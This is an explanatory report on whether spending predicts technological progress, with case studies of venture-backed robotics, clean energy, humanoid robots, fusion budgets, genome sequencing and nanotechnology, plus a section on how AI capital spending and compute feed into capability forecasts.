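Hirukawa and Ueda (2011), in *Venture Capital and Innovation*, tested which came first in 19 US manufacturing industries from 1968 to 2001. In most versions of the test, productivity growth helped predict how much money venture capitalists would put into new companies a year or more later. The evidence that investment predicted productivity growth was less consistent. Productivity grew faster two years after a rise in first investments, but if anything more slowly one year after, and later rounds of investment did not predict it. The two-year effect was small. A rise in first investments equal to 1% of an industry's research spending, which would have doubled them in a typical year, was followed by productivity growth about 0.1 percentage points higher. Hirukawa and Ueda concluded that investors mostly follow innovation. When they used patents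 instead of productivity, they found no evidence that either came first.

However, measured productivity misses many new technologies. Computers were the only industry in which government statisticians made a large effort to adjust for better quality, and productivity there grew by 11% a year. In the drug industry, measured productivity fell slightly on average, although venture capitalists helped build the biotechnology industry in those decades. The test also looked back at most four years, so it could not have detected the longer leads that are common in medicine.

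The two results may be compatible. In a companion paper, *Venture Capital and Industrial ''Innovation''*, Ueda and Hirukawa confirmed the link between venture capital and patents, which grew stronger in the late 1990s, but found no such effect on productivity. Firms can patent ideas that are never used in production, but productivity rises only once firms put a technology to work. Venture capital may therefore be a reasonable sign that a field will soon produce more patents, but a poor sign that its technology is close to wide use.

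### Booms bring more failures and bigger successes

The outcomes of venture deals also vary with when they are made. *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2013) followed 12,285 US start-ups first funded between 1985 and 2004. Those funded in a busy quarter (the 75th percentile for the number of start-ups funded) had a 35% chance of going bankrupt, against 20% for those funded in a quiet one (the 25th percentile). But among the companies that went public, those funded in busy quarters were worth about $54 million more on their first day of trading and had more patents, which other inventors cited more often.

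Venture funding and risk might rise together because exciting inventions both attract money and are risky. To check, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf looked at the money raised more than a year earlier by buyout funds, which buy established companies. Pension funds tend to increase their investments in buyout and venture funds together, so this money tracks the supply of capital rather than of new ideas. They found that extra capital still pushed venture investors towards riskier companies. In recessions, according to *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?* (Howell, Lerner and colleagues, 2020), investors move towards less innovative firms that are closer to making a profit.

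A forecaster should therefore expect companies funded in a boom to fail more often. But a boom also makes it more likely that investors will fund a strange idea that turns out to matter.

### Seven robot companies

Robotics start-ups of the 2000s and 2010s show that a company and its technology can fare very differently. The table compares four companies that closed with three that succeeded. These famous, well-documented cases were chosen for contrast, so their proportions don't indicate the success rate of robotics start-ups. The sums are approximate and come mostly from press reports.

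| Company | Money raised | What became of the company | What became of the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Robotics | $150 million | Closed in 2018 | Robot arms that work beside people: wide use, from other makers |
| Jibo | $73 million | Closed in 2018 | Talking home assistants: wide use, but as speakers; as robots, only sold |
| Anki | $200 million | Closed in 2019 | Small robots with personalities: sold, mainly as toys |
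| Willow Garage | Tens of millions, from its founder | Closed in 2014 | Its Robot Operating System: wide use; home robots like its PR2: demonstrated |
| Kiva Systems | $30 million | Amazon bought it in 2012 | Robots that carry warehouse shelves: wide use |
| iRobot | Under $50 million before going public in 2005 | Went bankrupt in 2025; its Chinese manufacturer took it over | Robot vacuum cleaners: wide use |
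| Universal Robots | A few million | Teradyne, a US maker of test equipment, bought it in 2015 for $285 million | Robot arms that work beside people: wide use |

The three successes raised less than $100 million between them before they were sold or went public, and Anki alone raised about twice that. This is partly because companies with paying customers don't need to keep raising money. The total a company has raised partly reflects how long it has survived without a profit, so a forecaster should not treat a larger total as a better sign.

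Rethink and the Danish company Universal Robots worked on nearly the same product. Rethink's founder, Rodney Brooks, had run MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory and co-founded iRobot, and he raised far more money than Universal Robots. But Universal Robots had a four-year head start, so most of Rethink's money came after the technology was on sale. Rethink's Baxter was also less precise than Universal's arms, and factories preferred precision. A forecaster who took Rethink's funding as a sign that such arms would spread would have been right, but Rethink's investors lost most of their money.

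Jibo, a talking robot for the kitchen counter, began with a crowdfunding campaign in 2014. Amazon began selling its Echo speaker a few months later. When Jibo reached customers in 2017, it cost $899, while a small Echo that could do many of the same things cost about $50. People wanted a machine at home that they could talk to, but few would pay for one that moved.

Scott Hassan, an early Google programmer, funded Willow Garage himself, without venture capital. Its closure would look like a failure in an investment database, but laboratories and companies around the world still use its software. iRobot, by contrast, brought robot vacuum cleaners into millions of homes, but by the 2020s Chinese rivals were selling better machines for less, and the company went bankrupt 23 years after releasing its first Roomba.

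### Investors lose, solar power wins

From 2006 to 2011, US venture capitalists put over $25 billion into clean energy. MIT researchers later estimated that the investors had lost more than half of it. Solyndra, a Californian company that made solar panels out of glass tubes, raised about $1 billion from private investors and borrowed over $500 million with a government guarantee, then went bankrupt in 2011. A123 Systems, which made lithium-ion batteries, went bankrupt in 2012.

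A forecaster who judged clean energy by those results would have been very wrong. The world had about 70 gigawatts of solar panels at the end of 2011 and more than 2,000 by the end of 2024. Electric cars with lithium-ion batteries also came into wide use. But most of the panels use ordinary silicon, which many of the failed start-ups had hoped to replace. Silicon was expensive when investors backed those start-ups, but its price collapsed as Chinese manufacturers expanded.

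Energy was also a poor fit for venture capital, which depends on cheap experiments. A software company can test its idea for a few hundred thousand dollars, whereas a solar company may have to build a factory before it learns whether its panels can compete. Tesla did earn its early investors enormous returns, as we would expect a few companies to do under the venture model.

A venture capital boom followed by a bust is weak evidence for or against a technology. Investors who backed solar power in 2006 were right that it would spread, but wrong about which kind would win and who would profit.

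### The humanoid boom of 2025 and 2026

In 1996, Honda showed a humanoid robot that could walk by itself, so investors in today's humanoids already knew such machines could walk. They hope that recent advances in AI will let one machine learn many kinds of manual work, which would make it useful in factories, warehouses and eventually homes.

Companies building humanoid robots have raised large sums. Figure, a Californian company, raised more than $1 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of $39 billion. The London company Humanoid raised $152 million in July 2026 at a valuation of $1.35 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Humanoid raises $152M at $1.35B valuation to bring human-like robots into factories* (2026). In November, Agility Robotics of Oregon went public by merging with a listed shell company. It raised about $465 million, including $201 million from investors led by the electronics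 manufacturer Foxconn, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker*.

Companies are also delivering many more robots, although the counts differ. Smart Analytics Global counted about 19,100 humanoids shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, up from 5,100 a year earlier, according to GDN Online. Counterpoint Research counted over 22,000. A Chinese industry committee counted over 40,000 from China alone, according to *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026). Counterpoint counted another 16,000 in the third quarter, bringing its total for the year above 38,000, according to HumanoidMegaHub, an industry news site.

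Those who think humanoids have arrived can cite revenue and profit as well as shipments. AgiBot, the largest maker, had revenue of nearly 2 billion yuan ($300 million) in the first half of 2026, almost twice as much as in all of 2025, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). Its rival Unitree, which also sells robot dogs, made a profit of 387 million yuan in nine months, while Rethink and Jibo never made one. The Chinese committee's report says the industry has moved from small trials to routine use.

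Sceptics point to how the robots are used. According to Counterpoint, more than 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of the year went to entertainment, research or the production of training data. Only 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to logistics, together about 4,000 robots, while factories install over half a million conventional industrial robots a year. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) puts the share for "industrial and commercial" uses at over 70%. Both figures can be right if "commercial" includes entertainment, such as robots hired to dance at theme parks.

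Alex Zhou, founder of the robot-hand maker LinkerBot, estimates that about 20,000 humanoids were installed in 2025 but that only a few thousand are really working, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). The report also includes Agility's accounts, which show that the company sold no robots in the first half of 2026 and had only $174,362 of revenue. In 2025, Agility had revenue of $1.78 million and an operating loss of $140 million, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美国人形机器人第一股要来了！去年营收1195万，估值167亿元* (2026).

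Agility's robot, Digit, works at a warehouse in Georgia run by the logistics company GXO, where it lifts plastic boxes from mobile robots onto conveyors. It has moved more than 100,000 of them, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). GXO announced that milestone in November 2025, seventeen months after the commercial agreement began, so Digit averaged roughly 200 boxes a day. One person could probably move that many in an hour or two. Figure says its robots loaded more than 90,000 metal parts at a BMW factory in South Carolina during 2025. Both are single, repetitive tasks in places that engineers prepared for the robots.

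Humanoid robots are sold fairly widely as performers and research tools. They are also sold as factory and warehouse workers, but in small numbers and for a few tasks. A general-purpose home helper has yet to arrive, and even Agility calls it a distant goal, according to *Agility Robotics halka açılıyor, Digit öne çıkıyor* (Küstür, 2026).

Brooks, the founder of Rethink, is the best-known sceptic. In a September 2025 essay he argued that companies train robot hands largely on videos of people at work, which do not record the sense of touch that people rely on heavily. He also warned that large walking robots are dangerous to stand near. A robot twice as tall with the same proportions weighs eight times as much, so it does far more damage if it falls. He expects that in about fifteen years many robots will be sold as "humanoids" but will have wheels and specialised grippers, and that investors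 will have lost a great deal of money on today's designs by then. In January 2026 he added that the hands of robots in practical use would still be far worse than human hands after 2036. Brooks has a stake in this, since he co-founded a company that makes wheeled warehouse robots.

Among the optimists, Smart Analytics Global expects shipments of about 60,000 humanoid robots in 2026 and half a million by 2030. Omdia thinks shipments could pass a million a year by the early 2030s, according to Fortune (2026). Some forecasts have already proved too low. Morgan Stanley expected Chinese sales of about 28,000 in 2026, but Chinese makers, which have some 97% of the market, had probably passed that level by September. Other forecasts were too high. Elon Musk had hoped Tesla would build about 5,000 Optimus robots in 2025, but by Omdia's count the company shipped a few hundred at most.

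Both sides could be right, because half a million humanoids a year might consist mainly of entertainers, guides and machines on wheels. A forecaster would need to know how many hours the robots work for paying customers, and whether those customers order more, to separate the two views. Agility has a $300 million order for 1,000 robots, with deliveries due in 2027. But the customer is a related party, and it will receive rights to buy 453 Agility shares for each robot if it orders at least 1,000. Repeat orders from warehouses with no stake in the company would be much better evidence of demand than this order or another round of investment.

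## When does more spending bring predictable progress?

Solar panels became steadily cheaper while venture capitalists were losing money on the companies that made them. Fusion power has received public funding for 75 years without producing a power plant. To use a budget to predict progress, a forecaster needs to know in advance which of these cases it resembles. The best evidence comes from performance curves, which relate a technology's cost to time or to the amount produced.

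### Two laws of falling cost

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, a rate he later revised to every two years. Forecasters now use "Moore's law" more generally, for any technology whose cost falls by the same percentage each year:

cost = a × e^(−m × years)

Here a is the starting cost and m sets how fast the cost falls. When m is 0.1, the cost falls by about 10% a year.

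Theodore Wright, an aircraft engineer, had proposed a different rule in 1936. He thought that costs fall as manufacturers gain experience, measured by cumulative production, the number of units that anyone has made so far:

cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−b)

Under Wright's law, each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the unit cost by 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, the cost falls by about 20% with each doubling. If the thousandth battery of some new kind costs $100, the 2,000th will cost $80, the 4,000th $64, and the millionth, after about ten doublings, roughly $11.

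Wright's law therefore lets a forecaster predict costs from a purchasing budget. Halving the battery's cost takes about 3.1 doublings, or 8,600 batteries in all. A government that bought the 7,600 extra batteries would pay about $490,000. Under Moore's law, the purchase would not affect the battery's cost, which depends only on the date.

It is hard to tell from past data which law is right. If production grows by a steady percentage each year and cost falls by a steady percentage, both laws fit equally well, as the researcher Sahal pointed out in 1979. Solar modules, for example, have become about 10% cheaper each year since 1980. If their cumulative production doubles every three years, the same record also fits a fall of about 26% per doubling.

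### How well do the curves forecast?

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested the laws on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. The researchers fitted each curve to the data up to a past year, then compared its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law.

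These tests support the use of trends, but they don't settle whether extra spending speeds up progress. To settle that, Nagy and colleagues would have needed many technologies whose production suddenly grew faster or slower, and their database had too few. A steady trend can still depend on spending. Chips, for example, kept to Moore's law only because the industry employed many times more researchers than it had in the 1970s.

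The forecasts were useful but rough. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues expected electricity from home solar panels to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they expected 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11. These ranges correspond to typical errors of a factor of two after 11 years and about five after 21.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how fast such errors grow. They made more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, and found that the average squared error (on a logarithmic scale) was roughly proportional to

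h + h²/m

where h is the number of years ahead and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The h comes from random shocks that add up over time, and the h²/m from measuring the trend on a short record. With five years of data, the formula gives 10 for a five-year forecast and 100 for a twenty-year one, so the typical error is about three times as large. With 16 years of data, the twenty-year figure falls from 100 to 45.

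We can now check part of their forecast for solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Their method gives a median of about $0.27 for 2024, with a 95% range of roughly $0.06 to $1.30. The actual price was around $0.10, well below the median but still within the very wide range.

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared expert and model-based forecasts of the 2019 costs of six energy technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, and the experts did worse. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges, which were generally narrower. The models' middle estimates were also closer for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, from CMCC, an Italian climate research centre.

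Models and experts both overestimated costs for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues suggest that widespread policies and market changes sped up progress across the energy sector. They acknowledge that data on six related technologies over at most ten years can't show that models always beat experts.

### What a curve needs

A forecaster can't draw a performance curve for a technology that nobody sells. Nagy and colleagues accepted a technology only if it had a consistent unit, such as a kilowatt-hour or a tonne, and at least ten years of both cost and production data without gaps. A forecaster using the same standard would have to wait a decade after the first sales.

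Even among products on sale, costs don't always fall. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement. The 13 included crude oil, refined sugar and US nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. They chose the remaining 53 using the whole record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. Their results therefore show how well trends continue among technologies that did improve, but overstate how often an early trend can be trusted.

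Nuclear power had a working product, large budgets and customers, yet each new American plant tended to cost more than the last. One likely reason is that builders adapt a nuclear plant to its site and to changing safety rules, while manufacturers can make millions of identical solar panels and learn from each batch.

Experts can judge this difference before any cost data exist. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues, who ask experts how complex a technology's parts are and how much they must be adapted for customers. They estimate the likely cost fall per doubling from older technologies with similar ratings. In tests on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83–100% of actual costs. The experts were much worse at estimating costs directly.

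Cost projections can be far off even when the figure for the cost fall per doubling is correct. *The structure of technological learning* examines electrolysers, machines that split water to make hydrogen. Its projections differed greatly, with the same cost fall per doubling, depending on whether the model treated all designs and regions as learning together.

A forecast from Wright's law also requires a forecast of demand. According to *From Sputnik to Starship*, launching a kilogram into orbit costs about $3,800 now and could cost $300 in 2040. But the $300 forecast assumes that the mass launched keeps growing at 13.3% a year, its average rate since 2010. If fewer customers want satellites than expected, the price will reach $300 later.

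For technologies not yet on sale, forecasters sometimes track the number of research papers instead of costs and fit an S-curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. Glavackij, Percia David and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond S-curves*, found that this method usually did no better than a simple statistical baseline, and that for a few emerging technologies its error was about a hundred times larger than the baseline's. When a technology is new, there are too few data points to show where the curve will bend, and by the time there are enough, much of the growth has already happened.

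### Fusion's dated budgets

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually two forms of hydrogen, at temperatures above 100 million °C. Its developers have never had a product whose price they could plot. In 1976 American officials instead tried to link spending to progress by estimating what each step towards a power plant would cost.

ERDA, the energy research agency that preceded the Department of Energy, set out five possible programmes, called "Logics", in its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976). Each led to a demonstration reactor, a plant that would prove fusion could supply electricity commercially. The costs cover the period from 1978 until the reactor starts.

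| Programme | Funding | Demonstration reactor | Total cost (billions of 1978 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic I | Level research budget | "might never be built" | Not given |
| Logic II | Moderate growth | 2005 | 16.2 |
| Logic III | Aggressive | 1998 | 15.5 |
| Logic IV | Accelerated | 1993 | 14.8 |
| Logic V | As fast as practical | 1990 | 20.1 |

Logic IV was cheaper than Logic II because laboratories would need operating money for 12 fewer years. The dates also depended on the physics. Under the Logic III budget, the planners thought the most promising kind of reactor might be ready in 1995 if early results were good, or in 2005 if they were disappointing. That ten-year range was wider than the seven-year gap between the target dates of Logic II and Logic III, which differed in funding.

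Congress did not fund Logic III. The table uses the yearly appropriations from Rowberg's *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (2000), converted to 1978 dollars with his inflation figures.

| Fiscal year | Logic II ($ million) | Logic III ($ million) | Appropriated ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978 | 303 | 410 | 325 |
| 1982 | 403 | 755 | 322 |
| 1986 | 506 | 794 | 231 |
| 1990 | 613 | 746 | 173 |

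From 1980 onwards, the programme received less than even Logic II required. By the end of 1998, when the Logic III reactor should have been running, Congress had provided about $4.5 billion in 1978 dollars, less than a third of the planned total. A 1980 act set a target of 2000 for a demonstration reactor, but Congress never appropriated the money to meet it. Interest faded as energy became less of a political problem, and ERAB (1986), the department's advisory board, noted that the department's plan no longer explicitly included a prototype demonstration.

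### Can anyone score the 1976 forecast?

ERDA's forecast of 1998 for fusion depended on funding for Logic III, which Congress never provided, so neither supporters nor sceptics can claim that the forecast proved them right.

Some parts of the forecast can still be checked. Congress did pay for the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor, a doughnut-shaped machine at Princeton that held hot gas in place with magnets. ERDA expected it to start in mid-1981, and it started in December 1982. Officials hoped it would release as much fusion energy as the heating put in, but in 1994 it released about a quarter of that. ITER, a much larger machine that governments agreed to build in France in 2006, was supposed to start in 2016, but its managers now expect research to begin in 2034. Both projects received money and still ran late, so the 1998 date was probably too optimistic even with full funding.

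The forecast for low funding came closer to being tested. ERDA warned that a practical fusion system might never be built on a level research budget, and half a century later nobody has built one. But someone who thought fusion would fail at any budget would have predicted the same, so the lack of a working system is little evidence that more money would have worked.

A forecaster in 1976 might have given fusion a 50% chance of success by 1998 with full funding, almost no chance without it, and a 10% chance of getting the money. The overall chance would then have been about 5%, and we could score that forecast today.

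### Fusion in 2026

Private investors now supply much of the money for fusion. Fusion companies raised $4.48 billion in the year to July 2026, bringing the total to $14.24 billion, according to World Nuclear News' *Fusion industry raised USD4.5 billion in past year, report says* (2026). Commonwealth Fusion Systems, founded by MIT researchers, has raised $4 billion of that total. World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) reports that the company is finishing assembly of a test machine called SPARC and plans to supply the grid in the early 2030s.

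The National Ignition Facility in California is the only machine that has released more fusion energy than it took to drive the reaction, as Shankland (2026) writes for Commonwealth in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*. It did so in December 2022 using lasers. The US government built it mainly for nuclear-weapons research, so someone tracking only the fusion-energy budget would have missed the programme that achieved this. The lasers drew about a hundred times more energy as electricity than the fusion reaction released, so no one has yet demonstrated a fusion power plant.

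About 70% of fusion companies nevertheless expect commercial fusion electricity by the 2030s, according to Banks's *Private investment in fusion firms jumps by $4.5bn* (2026). Helion plans to supply Microsoft by 2028, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026).

Fusion companies' estimates of the money they need to reach commercial power range from $100 million to $10.9 billion and average about $2.7 billion, according to the industry's own survey, reported in *全球核聚变产业一年融资近45亿美元，加速筹备商业化* (2026) from the Chinese business outlet 第一财经. By comparison, the Logic III programme would cost at least $60 billion in today's money. Better magnets and computers explain some of the difference, but companies also have a reason to give investors low figures. Because the companies' estimates differ a hundredfold, the amount raised so far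 is a poor guide to how close a power plant is.

### Four conditions

Solar panels and fusion differ in ways that a forecaster could have seen early on. Spending is most informative when a technology meets four conditions:

1. Somebody has a method that works, even if it is expensive or performs badly.
2. Records show how cost or performance responded to earlier increases in production or spending.
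3. Engineers know what they would build next with more money.
4. Customers already pay for the current version.

Customers matter partly because their purchases keep funding development. Satellite operators bought solar cells when they were extremely expensive, and later buyers paid for each further fall in price. Fusion research, by contrast, depended on yearly votes in Congress. Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI met the first three conditions because GPT-2 worked, larger models had performed better, and a much larger one was the obvious next step.

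These conditions are based on solar power and fusion, so other technologies are a fairer test. The table applies the conditions to genome sequencing and nanotechnology at dates when governments were committing new money.

| Condition | Fusion, 1976 | Fusion, 2026 | Genome sequencing, 2004 | Nanotechnology products, 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working method | No | Partly: net energy in one laser machine | Yes | For some products |
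| Measured response | Partly: better machines, no net energy | Partly: better machines, no net electricity | Yes: cost per genome | No common measure |
| Known next step | Yes, on paper | Yes: SPARC and similar machines | Partly: several rival methods | No |
| Paying customers | No | No: only contracts for future power | Yes: laboratories | For some products |

### Genome sequencing

The Human Genome Project, which began in 1990, planned to read the order of all the chemical letters in human DNA in 15 years for about $3 billion. A working method for this sequencing had existed since 1977, and companies already sold machines that automated it. The project finished in 2003, two years early and within its budget.

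In 2004 the US National Human Genome Research Institute began funding research to cut the cost of sequencing a genome to $100,000 within five years and $1,000 within ten. By its own figures, the cost fell below $100,000 in 2009, on schedule, and came close to $1,000 in about 2015, roughly a year late. That is a much better record than the robotics roadmaps had.

A forecaster using the four conditions would have correctly expected steady progress but badly underestimated its speed. The institute's figures fell from about $95 million per genome in 2001 to about $7 million in October 2007. If that trend had continued, a genome would have cost about $1.3 million in October 2011. It actually cost less than $8,000, because laboratories had switched to new machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once. In Farmer and Lafond's data, sequencing improved faster than any other technology, with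 its cost falling by more than half each year on average, but its progress was also the least regular. In general, the faster a technology's cost fell, the more its yearly progress varied.

Cheap sequencing also didn't bring new medicines as quickly as its cost fell. The records measured the cost of reading DNA, so they could support forecasts only of that cost.

### Nanotechnology

The US government launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000 and has since spent more than $40 billion on it. Nanotechnology works with structures less than about 100 billionths of a metre across. NSF officials predicted that products using it would be worth $1 trillion a year by about 2015. One consultancy later reported that sales had passed that figure, but it counted the full price of phones and cars that contained only small amounts of nanomaterial.

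The label covered technologies with very different prospects. Computer chips met all four conditions in 2001, and their parts shrank below the 100-nanometre limit within a few years, as the industry had planned. Carbon nanotubes reached the market, mostly as additives in batteries and plastics. Researchers have demonstrated computers with nanotube transistors, but nobody sells them. Tiny robots that repair the body from inside have not arrived. A forecaster could not have predicted from the initiative's total budget which of these would succeed, but could at least have identified chips by using the four conditions.

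*Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* reaches a similar conclusion about the "breakthrough" technologies that MIT's magazine *Technology Review* chose each year. The magazine's forecasts were poor, probably because it looked for advances in science. It might have made better predictions by following components that were already improving rapidly, such as chips and lasers.

One of nanotechnology's greatest successes would also have failed the four conditions. The Covid-19 vaccines from Pfizer and Moderna carry their genetic instructions into cells inside tiny particles of fat, and people received billions of doses within about two years. In 2001 nobody had a working medicine of this kind, a record of improvement or a customer. If a technology fails the conditions, that is a reason to ignore the size of its budget, but it is not evidence that the technology will fail.

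## How are compute and investment data used to forecast advanced AI?

Language models met all four conditions for informative spending once companies began to sell them, so forecasters have good reason to study AI budgets. They usually try to predict when AI will be able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In the Google DeepMind paper *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) separate the question of how much compute will be available at a given date from the question of what AI will be able to do with it. They consider the first much easier to answer.

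Compute is easier to connect to the final technology than grant money is, because the operations in a training run directly adjust the weights of the model that people use. A grant may pay for salaries, equipment or travel, and its effect on the final technology is hard to trace. Researchers can also train the same model design with different amounts of compute and measure how much the results improve, while economists had to rely on chance variation in the NIH's budget to measure the effects of grants. Forecasting a model's abilities from a budget still takes several steps, and the forecast loses some accuracy at each.

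### From dollars to chips

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. Most of the growth comes from AI data centres, though the totals also include other investments, such as Amazon's warehouses.

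The performance per dollar of AI chips has also grown about 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from a research group that collects data on AI. A budget that grows 84% a year should therefore buy about 1.84 × 1.49 = 2.7 times as much computing power each year. This is close to Epoch AI's estimate from chip sales, which is that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

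Converting spending into compute is less reliable over a single year. Performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. Shortages also raise prices. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told investors that compute bought at short notice costs it significantly more than compute under its multi-year contracts. In a shortage, a company's spending can therefore rise much faster than the compute it gets.

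### From chips to a training run

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, link it to money with this formula:

cost = operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves, and Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for the main phase of training. The chip in their calculation can do about 3.6 × 10^18 operations an hour, and they assume it rents for $1.50–3.00 an hour. At 25% utilisation and $2.25 an hour, a $100 million run comes to about 4 × 10^25 operations. Their ranges give between 1.8 × 10^25 and 8.3 × 10^25, so a forecaster who knows a run's exact budget may still be unsure of the number of operations by a factor of nearly five.

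Outsiders rarely know that budget, because companies spend most of their research compute on other things. Before the final run, which produces the model that the company releases, they test ideas at smaller scales, generate training data and train models that never leave the building. Denain and Wu compared the research compute bills of three companies with the estimated cost of their final runs:

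| Company | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (China) | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (China) | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

These are shares of spending, and the final runs probably account for a larger share of actual operations, because experiments leave chips idle more often. But two companies with the same research budget could train models of very different sizes, and one company could cut back on experiments to make its next run several times larger without raising its budget.

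Serving customers also takes compute. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and $2.7 billion on running its models for users, so serving users made up 40% of the total. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, less than a third of it on serving customers. Meanwhile, Anthropic's sales grew from about $4.5 billion in all of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone.

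That division may not last. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that the world's capacity to produce AI output was growing three- to fourfold a year and demand about tenfold. A company that can't meet demand has to turn customers away or take chips from its researchers. Better hardware and software for running models may ease the shortage. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

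### From training compute to effective compute

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same result with less computing. Since 2012, researchers have cut the compute needed to match the network that won ImageNet that year by a factor of about three each year. Genewein and colleagues report similar rates for language models, and one higher estimate of a factor of six. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate the gain at about 3.5 times a year.

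Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. If algorithms improve threefold in a year, a training run of 10^26 operations is equivalent to a run of 3 × 10^26 operations with the previous year's algorithms. Most of the improvement comes from many small changes, so the average rate of improvement has been fairly steady.

Researchers cannot observe effective compute directly, so they infer it from how much compute different models needed to reach the same score on a test. The estimate therefore depends on which test they choose. The test also has to be one that older models could pass, and a technique that reduces the compute needed to match an old model might help less at the largest scale.

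### From effective compute to error

A language model learns by predicting the next word in a text (strictly, the next fragment of a word). Its error is lower when it gave a higher probability to the word that actually came next. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained models with widely varying amounts of compute and found a regular relation, now called a scaling law:

error = a × (compute)^(−b)

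This relationship has the same form as Wright's law, with compute in place of cumulative production. Kaplan's team estimated b at about 0.05 for compute, so ten times as much compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, and a thousand times as much multiplies it by 0.71. An error of 2.5 on the usual scale represents the same uncertainty as a choice among 12 equally likely words. Ten times the compute would reduce that to about 9 words, and a thousand times would reduce it to about 6.

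DeepMind researchers refined the scaling law in 2022. They found that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text used to train them, and that model size and training text should grow together. They also added a minimum error to the law, because even a perfect model can't always guess the next word.

The scaling law lets a developer use small training runs to predict the error of a much larger one. OpenAI did this for GPT-4, its 2023 model, and the prediction was very accurate. Genewein and colleagues think such laws have predicted well over a limited range, but they mention cases in which simple ones predicted poorly.

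### From error to abilities

A forecaster can't work out from the scaling law which abilities a model will have at a given prediction error. GPT-3 got about 80% of three-digit additions right, while the next smaller version, with about a thirteenth as many weights, got less than 10% right. Prediction error fell smoothly between the two, and the law doesn't predict the point at which a model learns to add.

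Some sudden jumps in AI test scores come from how researchers score the test. If a model gets each digit of a ten-digit sum right half the time, it will get the whole sum right about once in a thousand tries. If its accuracy on each digit rises steadily to 90%, it will get about 35% of the sums right, and the ability will seem to appear suddenly on a test that counts only perfect answers. A forecaster who tracked accuracy on single digits would have seen the improvement coming. But the forecaster would have to know in advance which ability to track and how to break it into parts, which is hard for something like running a research project.

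Forecasters therefore extrapolate scores on tests of ability instead of the error. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index. The best models have gained 14 points a year on it since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models that don't reason have gained only 6 points a year. Epoch AI still describes the growth of training compute since 2020 with a single rate, so forecasters could not have predicted the faster progress from that rate alone. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which 30 governments and international organisations helped to guide, also finds that gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

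### How fast is each step growing?

The table compares the rates in *From AGI to ASI* with other recent estimates. Each figure is a multiple per year.

| Quantity | Genewein and colleagues | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.5 | 1.49 (Epoch AI) |
| Spending | 2.5 | 3.5 for a leading training run (Epoch AI) |
| Training compute | 4 | 5 (Epoch AI) |
| Algorithms | 3 | 3.5 (Whitfill and colleagues) |
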